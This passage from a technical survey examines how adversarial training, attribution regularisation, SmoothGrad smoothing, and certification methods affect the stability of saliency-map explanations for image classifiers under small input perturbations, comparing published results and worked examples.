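The function x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂) shows why adversarial training can leave explanations unstable. The attacker gains only by changing the output, so training against that attacker penalises the height of the ripple and not its slope. The table compares three ripples in x₂ with the same slope at x₂ = 0, where the attacker can move x₂ by 8/255:

| Ripple | Slope at x₂ = 0 | Largest fall in output |
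|---|---|---|
| sin(10x₂) | 10 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 sin(1000x₂) | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 sin(100,000x₂) | 10 | 0.0001 |

The first ripple is wide compared with the budget, so the output keeps falling as the attacker moves, and adversarial training strongly favours flattening it. The second completes five full waves within 8/255, so the attacker gains very little from it, and the third has almost no effect on the prediction. Adversarial training therefore limits slopes that persist over a distance of about ε but can leave in place those that change direction sooner.

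Real networks aren't sine waves, and the better similarity scores under noise suggest that adversarial training removes some of the ripples in their output, though the training objective doesn't require it to remove the narrow ones.

### Penalising unstable attributions

Researchers have therefore tried to train for stable explanations directly. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, minimise

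L(x, y) + λ × max over x′ near x of ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁.

Here IG(x, x′) uses Integrated Gradients to divide the change in loss between x and x′ among the features, and the L1 norm adds up the absolute values of these attributions. With a plain sum instead and λ = 1, the formula would be Mądry's objective, because the attributions add up to the change in loss. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) uses the same property to connect its training loss with Mądry's.

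The plain sum gives only weak control because attributions can cancel. For the ripple 0.01 sin(1000(x₂ − x₃)), raising both inputs by 0.03 from a point where x₂ = x₃ leaves the output unchanged but gives x₂ an attribution of 0.3 and x₃ an attribution of −0.3. The sum is 0, so adversarial training has nothing to penalise, even though the L1 norm is 0.6.

However, the penalty stays small for some ripples. With a ripple of 0.01 sin(1000x₂), the Integrated Gradients attribution of x₂ is the change in output, at most 0.02, so the L1 norm is also small. The plain gradient would still swing between 10 and −10, so the method suits Integrated Gradients better.

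Chen, Wu and colleagues used the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues on the explanation of one flower photograph. After the attack, 0.1% of the 1,000 top-ranked pixels were still in the top 1,000 for an ordinary network, compared with 58.8% and 60.1% for two versions of the new training. Across four datasets of digits, clothes, traffic signs and flowers, they report that the new training gives consistently more stable attributions than PGD training and comparably robust predictions.

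The method takes a lot of computation because Integrated Gradients needs gradients at several points for each image, and training on gradients requires second derivatives. Training also left the penalty much larger than the ordinary loss, which the researchers took as a sign that current optimisers may not handle the objective well.

### Stabilising explanations through the outputs

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, avoid second derivatives by placing requirements only on the network's outputs. Their method, ATEX, fine-tunes a trained network f into a new network g:

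1. Compute a smoothed explanation of an image x by averaging gradients over noisy copies.
2. Move x a random distance along the direction of the explanation, to a point xᵢ.
3. Move from xᵢ in a random direction at right angles to the explanation, to a point xₚ.
4. Train g to give the same output at xₚ as f gives at xᵢ, and the same output as f at x.

If the output never changes when the input moves at right angles to the explanation, the gradient must keep pointing along the explanation. The gradient's length may vary, but the relative importance of the pixels stays the same.

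Tang and colleagues compared ATEX with Dombrowski and colleagues' remedy of replacing ReLUs with softplus. On Fashion-MNIST, they attacked the explanations by suppressing the 50 highest-ranked pixels, then measured how many top-ranked pixels remained in the top set:

| Budget | Overlap, softplus only | Overlap, ATEX | Accuracy with ATEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 67.4% | 74.7% | 88.4% |
| 0.04 | 57.4% | 71.7% | 87.8% |
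| 0.08 | 48.4% | 70.2% | 87.0% |

Attacks designed to highlight a chosen 5-by-5-pixel square gave similar results. On MNIST, accuracy stayed near 99%, and ATEX had the higher overlap in five of six tests. These are good results for a small loss of accuracy, but both datasets consist of small greyscale images.

Like adversarial training, ATEX controls only outputs, so a narrow ripple with a height of 0.01 hardly affects its loss, however steep the ripple is. Although ATEX stands for adversarial training on explanations, it chooses its sideways moves at random and doesn't search for the worst one.

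### Adding the heatmap to adversarial training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, use four loss terms:

L(x, y) + 0.5 × [KL(f(x), f(x′)) + 0.2 × ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖₂] + BCE(e(x), M(x)) + R

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second compares the image with a PGD example x′ and penalises differences in the predicted probabilities (KL) and in the heatmaps e. The heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, which combines a layer's feature maps, weighting each by its influence on the class score. The third term (BCE) pulls the heatmap towards a guide M. R encourages correct labels and consistent heatmaps on blends of two training images, and keeps the heatmaps concise.

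The guide is a greyscale version of the photograph, so nobody has to mark the important regions by hand. However, training with this guide rewards the network for highlighting whatever is bright, including a bright background.

With a ResNet-50 and a PGD budget of 0.02 (about 5/255), the method kept 98.23% accuracy on the Caltech101 photo collection, compared with 77.43% for the best alternative. On LabelMe, another photo collection, it kept 55.66%, compared with 7.31%. However, the comparison didn't include PGD training or TRADES. Without the guide, accuracy under attack was 97.34% on Caltech101 and the same 55.66% on LabelMe, so the guide contributed little to the robustness.

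The guide's effect on the explanations was uneven too. Chen, Chen and colleagues measured how far the predicted probability falls when they remove the highlighted region. Adding the guide improved this figure on four of eight datasets and worsened it on the other four. They also measured how well the highlighted region alone supports the prediction, and the guide worsened this result on six of the eight.

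The researchers report that training takes 16% longer per pass through the data. That increase is probably not measured against ordinary training, since even one PGD step would add far more.

They show only three example pictures in which the highlighted region stays on a dog, and give no numerical measure of how much the heatmaps change under attack. The PGD example x′ is also designed to change the label, not the heatmap. The direction that changes the score fastest is usually almost at right angles to the one that changes the gradient fastest, so training on attacks against the label may leave a heatmap untested in the directions that an attacker on the explanation would choose.

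## Do random inputs and smoothing make explanations more stable?

Adversarial training can leave narrow ripples in a network's scores, which make the gradient change sharply while the label stays the same. Averaging the scores over many noisy copies of an image flattens these ripples, and the gradient of the average provably changes slowly. A defence that classifies a single random copy lacks this guarantee and can produce different heatmaps for the same image.

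### One random pass or an average

Suppose a defence tosses a coin to decide whether to move the picture by one pixel before passing it to the linear classifier, whose 3,072 weights are +0.01 or −0.01 with signs that vary at random from pixel to pixel. If the picture stays, the gradient with respect to the input is w. If it moves, each colour value is multiplied by its neighbour's weight, so the gradient is a shifted copy of w. The two gradients agree in sign at only about half of the values, so about half the attributions for the same image reverse between a run that moves the picture and one that doesn't.

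A system that averages the scores for both positions has a single gradient, which is the same on every run. It is +0.01 or −0.01 where the two weights agree and zero where they cancel.

An explanation should describe the computation that produced the prediction. If a system classifies one randomly transformed copy of the input, its developer should save the random draw and explain the prediction for that copy. If the system averages the probabilities over 20 copies, the explanation should average the gradients over the same 20.

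### SmoothGrad

*SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced this kind of averaging as a way to clean up speckled saliency maps. It adds Gaussian noise to the image n times, computes the gradient for each copy and takes the mean:

(1/n) × [∇f(x + η₁) + … + ∇f(x + ηₙ)]

The noise usually has a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). Because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average, SmoothGrad estimates, more and more closely as n grows, the gradient of the smoothed function

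F(x) = E[f(x + η)], where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

Dombrowski and colleagues linked this to their own remedy, which replaces ReLUs with the smoother softplus when computing the explanation. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on that input, the average slope is 0.16 at −0.1, 0.5 at zero and 0.84 at 0.1, so the jump becomes a gradual rise, much like the slope of softplus. They proved that the two methods match for a single layer when the noise has a nearly normal distribution. For deeper networks, they observed only that the two methods produce similar-looking maps.

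Softplus and SmoothGrad both recovered the original heatmaps from manipulated images. An attacker who targeted the smoothed maps directly found them much harder to manipulate than the unsmoothed ones. Softplus needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

Smoothing stabilises the gradient of x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂) only if the noise is large enough. Averaging sin(kx₂) over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies it by exp(−k²σ²/2). With σ = 0.01 and k = 1000, this factor is about 10⁻²², so the sine term effectively disappears and the gradient is (1, 0) everywhere. With σ = 0.001, the factor is 0.61, and the slope along x₂ still varies between about −6 and 6.

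Noise of 0.01 hardly affects a wide ripple such as sin(10x₂), but adversarial training at 8/255 strongly favours flattening it, so the two methods could complement each other.

### A limit on how fast the gradient can change

If the score f always lies between 0 and 1, the smoothed function obeys a general limit, however irregular f is. Choose any direction of length 1, and let z be the noise in that direction divided by σ. Differentiating the Gaussian density twice shows that the second derivative of F in that direction is

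(1/σ²) × E[f(x + η) × (z² − 1)].

The factor z² − 1 is positive when |z| is above 1 and negative when it is below. The expression is therefore largest if f is 1 wherever |z| > 1 and 0 everywhere else. Its value is then 2φ(1)/σ² = 0.484/σ², where φ(1) = 0.242 is the height of the normal density at 1. The opposite choice of f gives −0.484/σ². Since this holds in every direction,

‖∇F(x + δ) − ∇F(x)‖₂ ≤ (0.484/σ²) × ‖δ‖₂.

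*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proves a looser version with 1 in place of 0.484.

With σ = 0.5, the gradient can change by at most 1.94 times the distance the image moves. Moving the image by 0.1 therefore changes the gradient by at most 0.19, while the gradient itself can be up to 0.80 long. An attack that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image by 1.74, which raises the limit to 3.4. This limit guarantees nothing, because two gradients of length at most 0.80 can't differ by more than 1.6.

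The bound also limits only the absolute change in an explanation. Software usually rescales a heatmap before displaying it, so what the user sees depends on the relative change. A lemma in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) implies that where the smoothed score is 0.99, its gradient has a length of at most 0.053 at this noise level. The bound can't rule out that an input change of length 0.03 would cancel such a gradient. It therefore gives the least relative protection to explanations of very confident predictions.

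The result covers averaged probabilities but not the raw class scores that many attributions explain, because those scores have no fixed range. It also doesn't cover the majority-vote label, which changes abruptly rather than gradually, so its gradient is zero except at the decision boundary, where it is undefined.

The share of votes for "cat" lies between 0 and 1 and satisfies the limit, but its gradient is hard to compute. Each copy's label has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so averaging the gradients gives zero. The developer has to estimate the gradient from how the votes vary with the noise. In *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020), the number of samples needed for this estimate grows in proportion to the number of input values.

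A real system also averages over a finite number of copies. With 50 fixed noise patterns, the average of a ReLU network is still piecewise linear, and its gradient jumps at the borders between pieces. Each jump usually comes from a single copy, so it is a fiftieth as large as in the original network.

### A steadier map of a different function

A SmoothGrad map describes the smoothed function F, which is the right function to explain if the deployed system averages its probabilities over the same noise. If the system instead runs the original network on the unaltered image, the map describes a different function from the one in use. The two can differ because ordinary networks often misclassify heavily noisy images. Training on noisy images should reduce this difference, and *SmoothGrad* reports that it also makes the maps more coherent.

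Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared SmoothGrad with other methods on six ImageNet networks. They measured faithfulness by revealing pixels in order of attribution and recording how quickly the network's confidence rose (higher is better). To measure stability, they divided the relative change in the attribution map by the relative change in the image, and took the largest ratio across 50 random changes (lower is better).

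| Network | Faithfulness, Integrated Gradients | Faithfulness, SmoothGrad | Instability, Integrated Gradients | Instability, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 30.3 | 102.3 |
| EfficientNet | 0.36 | 0.25 | 18.8 | 17.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 23.1 | 24.1 |
| ViT-Base | 0.54 | 0.37 | 20.6 | 12.5 |
| EVA-02 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 134.2 | 16.8 |
| DeiT3 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 42.1 | 40.3 |

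In absolute terms, SmoothGrad's maps changed 5 to 17 times less than those of Integrated Gradients. In relative terms, they were clearly more stable on only two networks and much less stable on one. They were also less faithful to the original network every time. The two methods differ in more than noise, because SmoothGrad here averages plain gradients, while Integrated Gradients follows a path from a baseline.

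Adding noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range. A black pixel, for example, gets an impossible negative brightness half the time. *AdaptGrad* (2024) found that almost every SmoothGrad map contains noise from such out-of-range samples, in a proportion as high as 12.62%.

The result also depends on whether the function or its attribution maps are averaged. Integrated Gradients was unstable for x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000(x₂ − x₃)), where it gave x₂ and x₃ attributions of 5 and −5. Applying it to the smoothed function with σ = 0.01 brings both to zero. Averaging its maps over noisy inputs, which is how SmoothGrad combines with other methods, only brings them to about 0.44 and −0.44, almost as large as the 0.5 for x₁. The paths to all the noisy inputs start at the same baseline, so they hardly differ near it, and averaging doesn't cancel the sine term's effect there. The averaged map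 is stable, but it still gives x₂ and x₃ far too much influence.

### Certifying the top-ranked pixels

In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) tested whether adversarial training protects explanations. They attacked the saliency maps of two small MNIST networks and measured what share of the pixels ranked in the top quarter stayed there. The share was 57.3% for an ordinary network and 58.5% for one trained against attacks on its predicted labels. Training against attacks on the map itself raised the share above 80%, but did not guarantee stability.

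To get a guarantee, they applied randomised smoothing to the map. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, smoothing limits how fast any quantity between 0 and 1 can change, and the limit depends only on the noise level. The quantity can be a pixel's attribution as well as a class probability. Their method, Sparsified SmoothGrad, works as follows:

1. Add noise to the image and compute the size of the gradient at each colour value.
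2. Set the largest 10% of these to 1 and the rest to 0.
3. Repeat with fresh noise and average the results.

Each value's final score is the share of noisy copies in which it ranked in the top 10%. Suppose one value has a score of 60%, σ is 0.2 and the attacker can change the image by an L2 distance of ρ = 0.03. The attacker can lower this score and raise a rival's at the same time, each by ρ/σ on the scale of standard deviations. A rival can therefore overtake it only if its own score is above

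Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.60) − 2ρ/σ) = 48%.

The certificate extends this comparison to the K highest-ranked values. At least i of them stay in the top K if none of the top i can fall behind any value originally at or below rank 2K − i. For fewer than i to stay, more than K − i values from below rank K would have to enter the top K. At least one of these would have started below rank 2K − i. It can't overtake any of the top i, so if it entered the top K, all of the top i would still be there too, and at least i would have stayed.

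The scores are estimates, so the certificate must allow for sampling error. With the usual 50 copies of a 224 by 224 colour image, the allowance is 0.395 for each score, and no realistic gap between scores is large enough to be certified. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduced the allowance to 0.031. With that allowance, a rival's score in the example must be below 42% instead of 48%.

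Even with 8,192 copies, ordinary SmoothGrad maps had almost no guarantee, while the sparsified version had useful guarantees on ImageNet at an L2 distance of 0.03. This distance is very small, allowing an attacker to change at most 58 of the image's 150,528 colour values by a single step of 1/255.

### Certifying each pixel

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies each pixel separately, for any attribution method, so it identifies which pixels are safe, which a guaranteed overlap doesn't. The method marks the top K% of pixels on each noisy copy as important and the rest as unimportant. If, with 99.9% confidence, a pixel gets the same mark on more than 75% of all possible noisy copies, that mark holds for any change to the image within an L2 distance of σΦ⁻¹(0.75). Otherwise the method abstains on that pixel. With σ = 0.15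 the distance is 0.10, enough to change 650 colour values by one step each.

Using only 100 noisy copies of each image limits the distance that can be certified. Requiring 95% agreement between copies would extend this distance to 0.25, but in the experiments no method had any certified pixels at that threshold. This is because 100 copies are too few for 99.9% confidence. If a pixel's true agreement rate were only 95%, all 100 copies would still agree 0.6% of the time, which is more than the 0.1% allowed.

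The researchers compared 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet pictures and five networks. When they computed the maps at the level of input pixels, they could certify almost nothing for the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE did best. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and gives a pixel a high score if the network is confident when that pixel is visible. Both methods also did well when the researchers deleted the certified pixels and checked whether the network's confidence fell.

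However, certifying RISE takes far more network runs than certifying the other methods that did well at the input level. RISE used 6,000 masks per map, so 100 noisy copies require 600,000 runs for one picture.

For all methods, maps were more stable when computed at the network's last spatial layer and then enlarged to the size of the image. The plain gradient had one of the highest certification rates at that layer, but its maps were nearly constant grids that located the right object no better than chance.

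Known attacks on explanations are much larger than these certified distances. Ghorbani and colleagues changed heatmaps significantly by altering colour values by at most 2/255. For an image of this size, this change can have an L2 length of about 3, thirty times the distance Anani and colleagues certify.

### Revealing more of the picture

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) study a different kind of stability. They treat an explanation as a set of features that should be enough for the prediction, and test whether revealing a few more features changes it. In one example, a network predicted "loggerhead sea turtle" from the patches that LIME selected from a photograph, but "coral reef" when three more patches were visible.

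Their measure, soft stability, is the probability that the prediction stays the same when up to r more randomly chosen features become visible. The researchers divided each image into 196 patches, showed the network the top 49 and revealed random selections of the others. By a standard inequality, about 150 random selections (ln(2/0.1)/(2 × 0.1²)) are enough to estimate the probability to within ten percentage points with 90% confidence. The method works for any model and requires no noise or smoothing, but it doesn't show whether someone could manipulate the heatmap by altering pixels.

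Jin and colleagues also offer a test for hard stability, meaning that no selection of up to r features changes the prediction. If 22 random selections all leave the prediction unchanged, they conclude with 90% confidence that at most 10% of selections would change it. This is much weaker than hard stability, because 22 tests would probably miss a few selections that change the prediction among the 518,665 ways to reveal three of the 147 hidden patches.

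An earlier method, MuS, guarantees hard stability by averaging the model's predictions over random masks that keep each feature with probability λ. The guarantee covers at most 1/(2λ) additional features. If the masks keep a quarter of an image's patches, it covers at most two more, and such heavy masking makes the classifier less accurate. Jin and colleagues found that milder masking, with λ of at least 0.5, often improved soft stability with little loss of accuracy. On images, LIME and SHAP explanations had higher soft stability than those from gradient-based methods.

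### Steadier weights instead of noise

Myana and colleagues stabilise Integrated Gradients without adding noise. Their method, ERIG, follows the same path from a baseline to the image. At each step it divides the change in the score among the features according to the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / [exp(g₁²/τ) + … + exp(g_N²/τ)],

where gᵢ is the slope for feature i and N is the number of features. A larger τ makes the weights more equal, so a sudden change in one slope affects them less. If τ is very large, every pixel gets the same attribution, which is perfectly stable and useless. The researchers chose τ = 3, and a step then takes about 25% longer than with Integrated Gradients.

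They also attacked the explanations with 100 gradient steps from each of three random starts, keeping the predicted label fixed. They used softplus only to compute the attack and measured the results on the original networks:

| Network | Absolute change, Integrated Gradients | Absolute change, ERIG | Relative instability, Integrated Gradients | Relative instability, ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 2.04 | 0.00013 | 117.3 | 1.0 |
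| EfficientNet | 1.27 | 0.00090 | 65.0 | 14.2 |
| MobileNetV4 | 1.76 | 0.00091 | 40.6 | 11.1 |
| ViT-Base | 1.29 | 0.00032 | 52.3 | 4.4 |

On MobileNetV4, ERIG looks about 1,900 times more stable in absolute terms but less than four times more stable in relative terms. The absolute figures are misleading because ERIG spreads the attribution over many pixels. A total of 1 divided equally among 150,528 values gives a map with an L2 length of 0.0026, so any change to it is also small. The relative measure can also overstate the stability of a map with an even background, because the background increases the map's total size without giving the user any information. Counting how many top-ranked pixels stay at the top would avoid both problems.

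The attack may also have been too weak. On ResNet101 and ViT-Base, ERIG's relative instability was slightly lower under attack than under 50 random changes. The measure divides by the length of the change, and attacks tend to make longer changes, which could explain part of the difference.

ERIG ranked pixels about as faithfully as the best alternative on the six ImageNet networks, but it can fail badly where slopes are misleading. For x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂), with τ = 3 and x₁ = 0.5, it gives x₂ more than 90% of the credit at all three points across which the plain gradient fluctuated. The explanation is stable, but x₂ contributes at most 0.01 to the output.

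### Random resizing, padding and purification

The gradient bound and the heatmap certificates depend on Gaussian noise, so they don't carry over to other random defences. Padding moves a picture without blurring its colour values. If a network's response to one value has a steep ripple, moving the picture makes the ripple act on a different value, and averaging over positions spreads the ripple out but doesn't flatten it. Random resizing and padding therefore don't guarantee stable explanations in general, even if the system averages over all 12,528 patterns.

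Purification might help more. If DiffPure with fixed noise shrank attacks as much as it shrinks random changes, an attack of 8/255 would become one of about 1.8/255, but that is close to the 2/255 that was enough to change heatmaps on ImageNet. Purification also replaces some of the image's detail, so a heatmap of the purified image may highlight something that isn't in the original.

A direct test of these defences would need several steps:

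1. Explain the same unaltered image under many random draws, and map each heatmap back to the original pixel positions. This measures how much the explanation varies without an attacker.
2. Attack the heatmap while keeping the label fixed, using gradients averaged over many draws, and repeat the attack with the draws known.
3. Compare the results with those for the undefended network and for Gaussian averaging with the same number of network runs.
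4. Remove the highlighted pixels from the original image and run the whole defended system again, to check that the explanation is faithful to that system.

For DiffPure, the attack in step 2 would need second derivatives through a hundred denoising steps. Even first derivatives were so difficult to compute that early evaluations of DiffPure were misleading. It would be more practical to start with a purifier that denoises in a single step.
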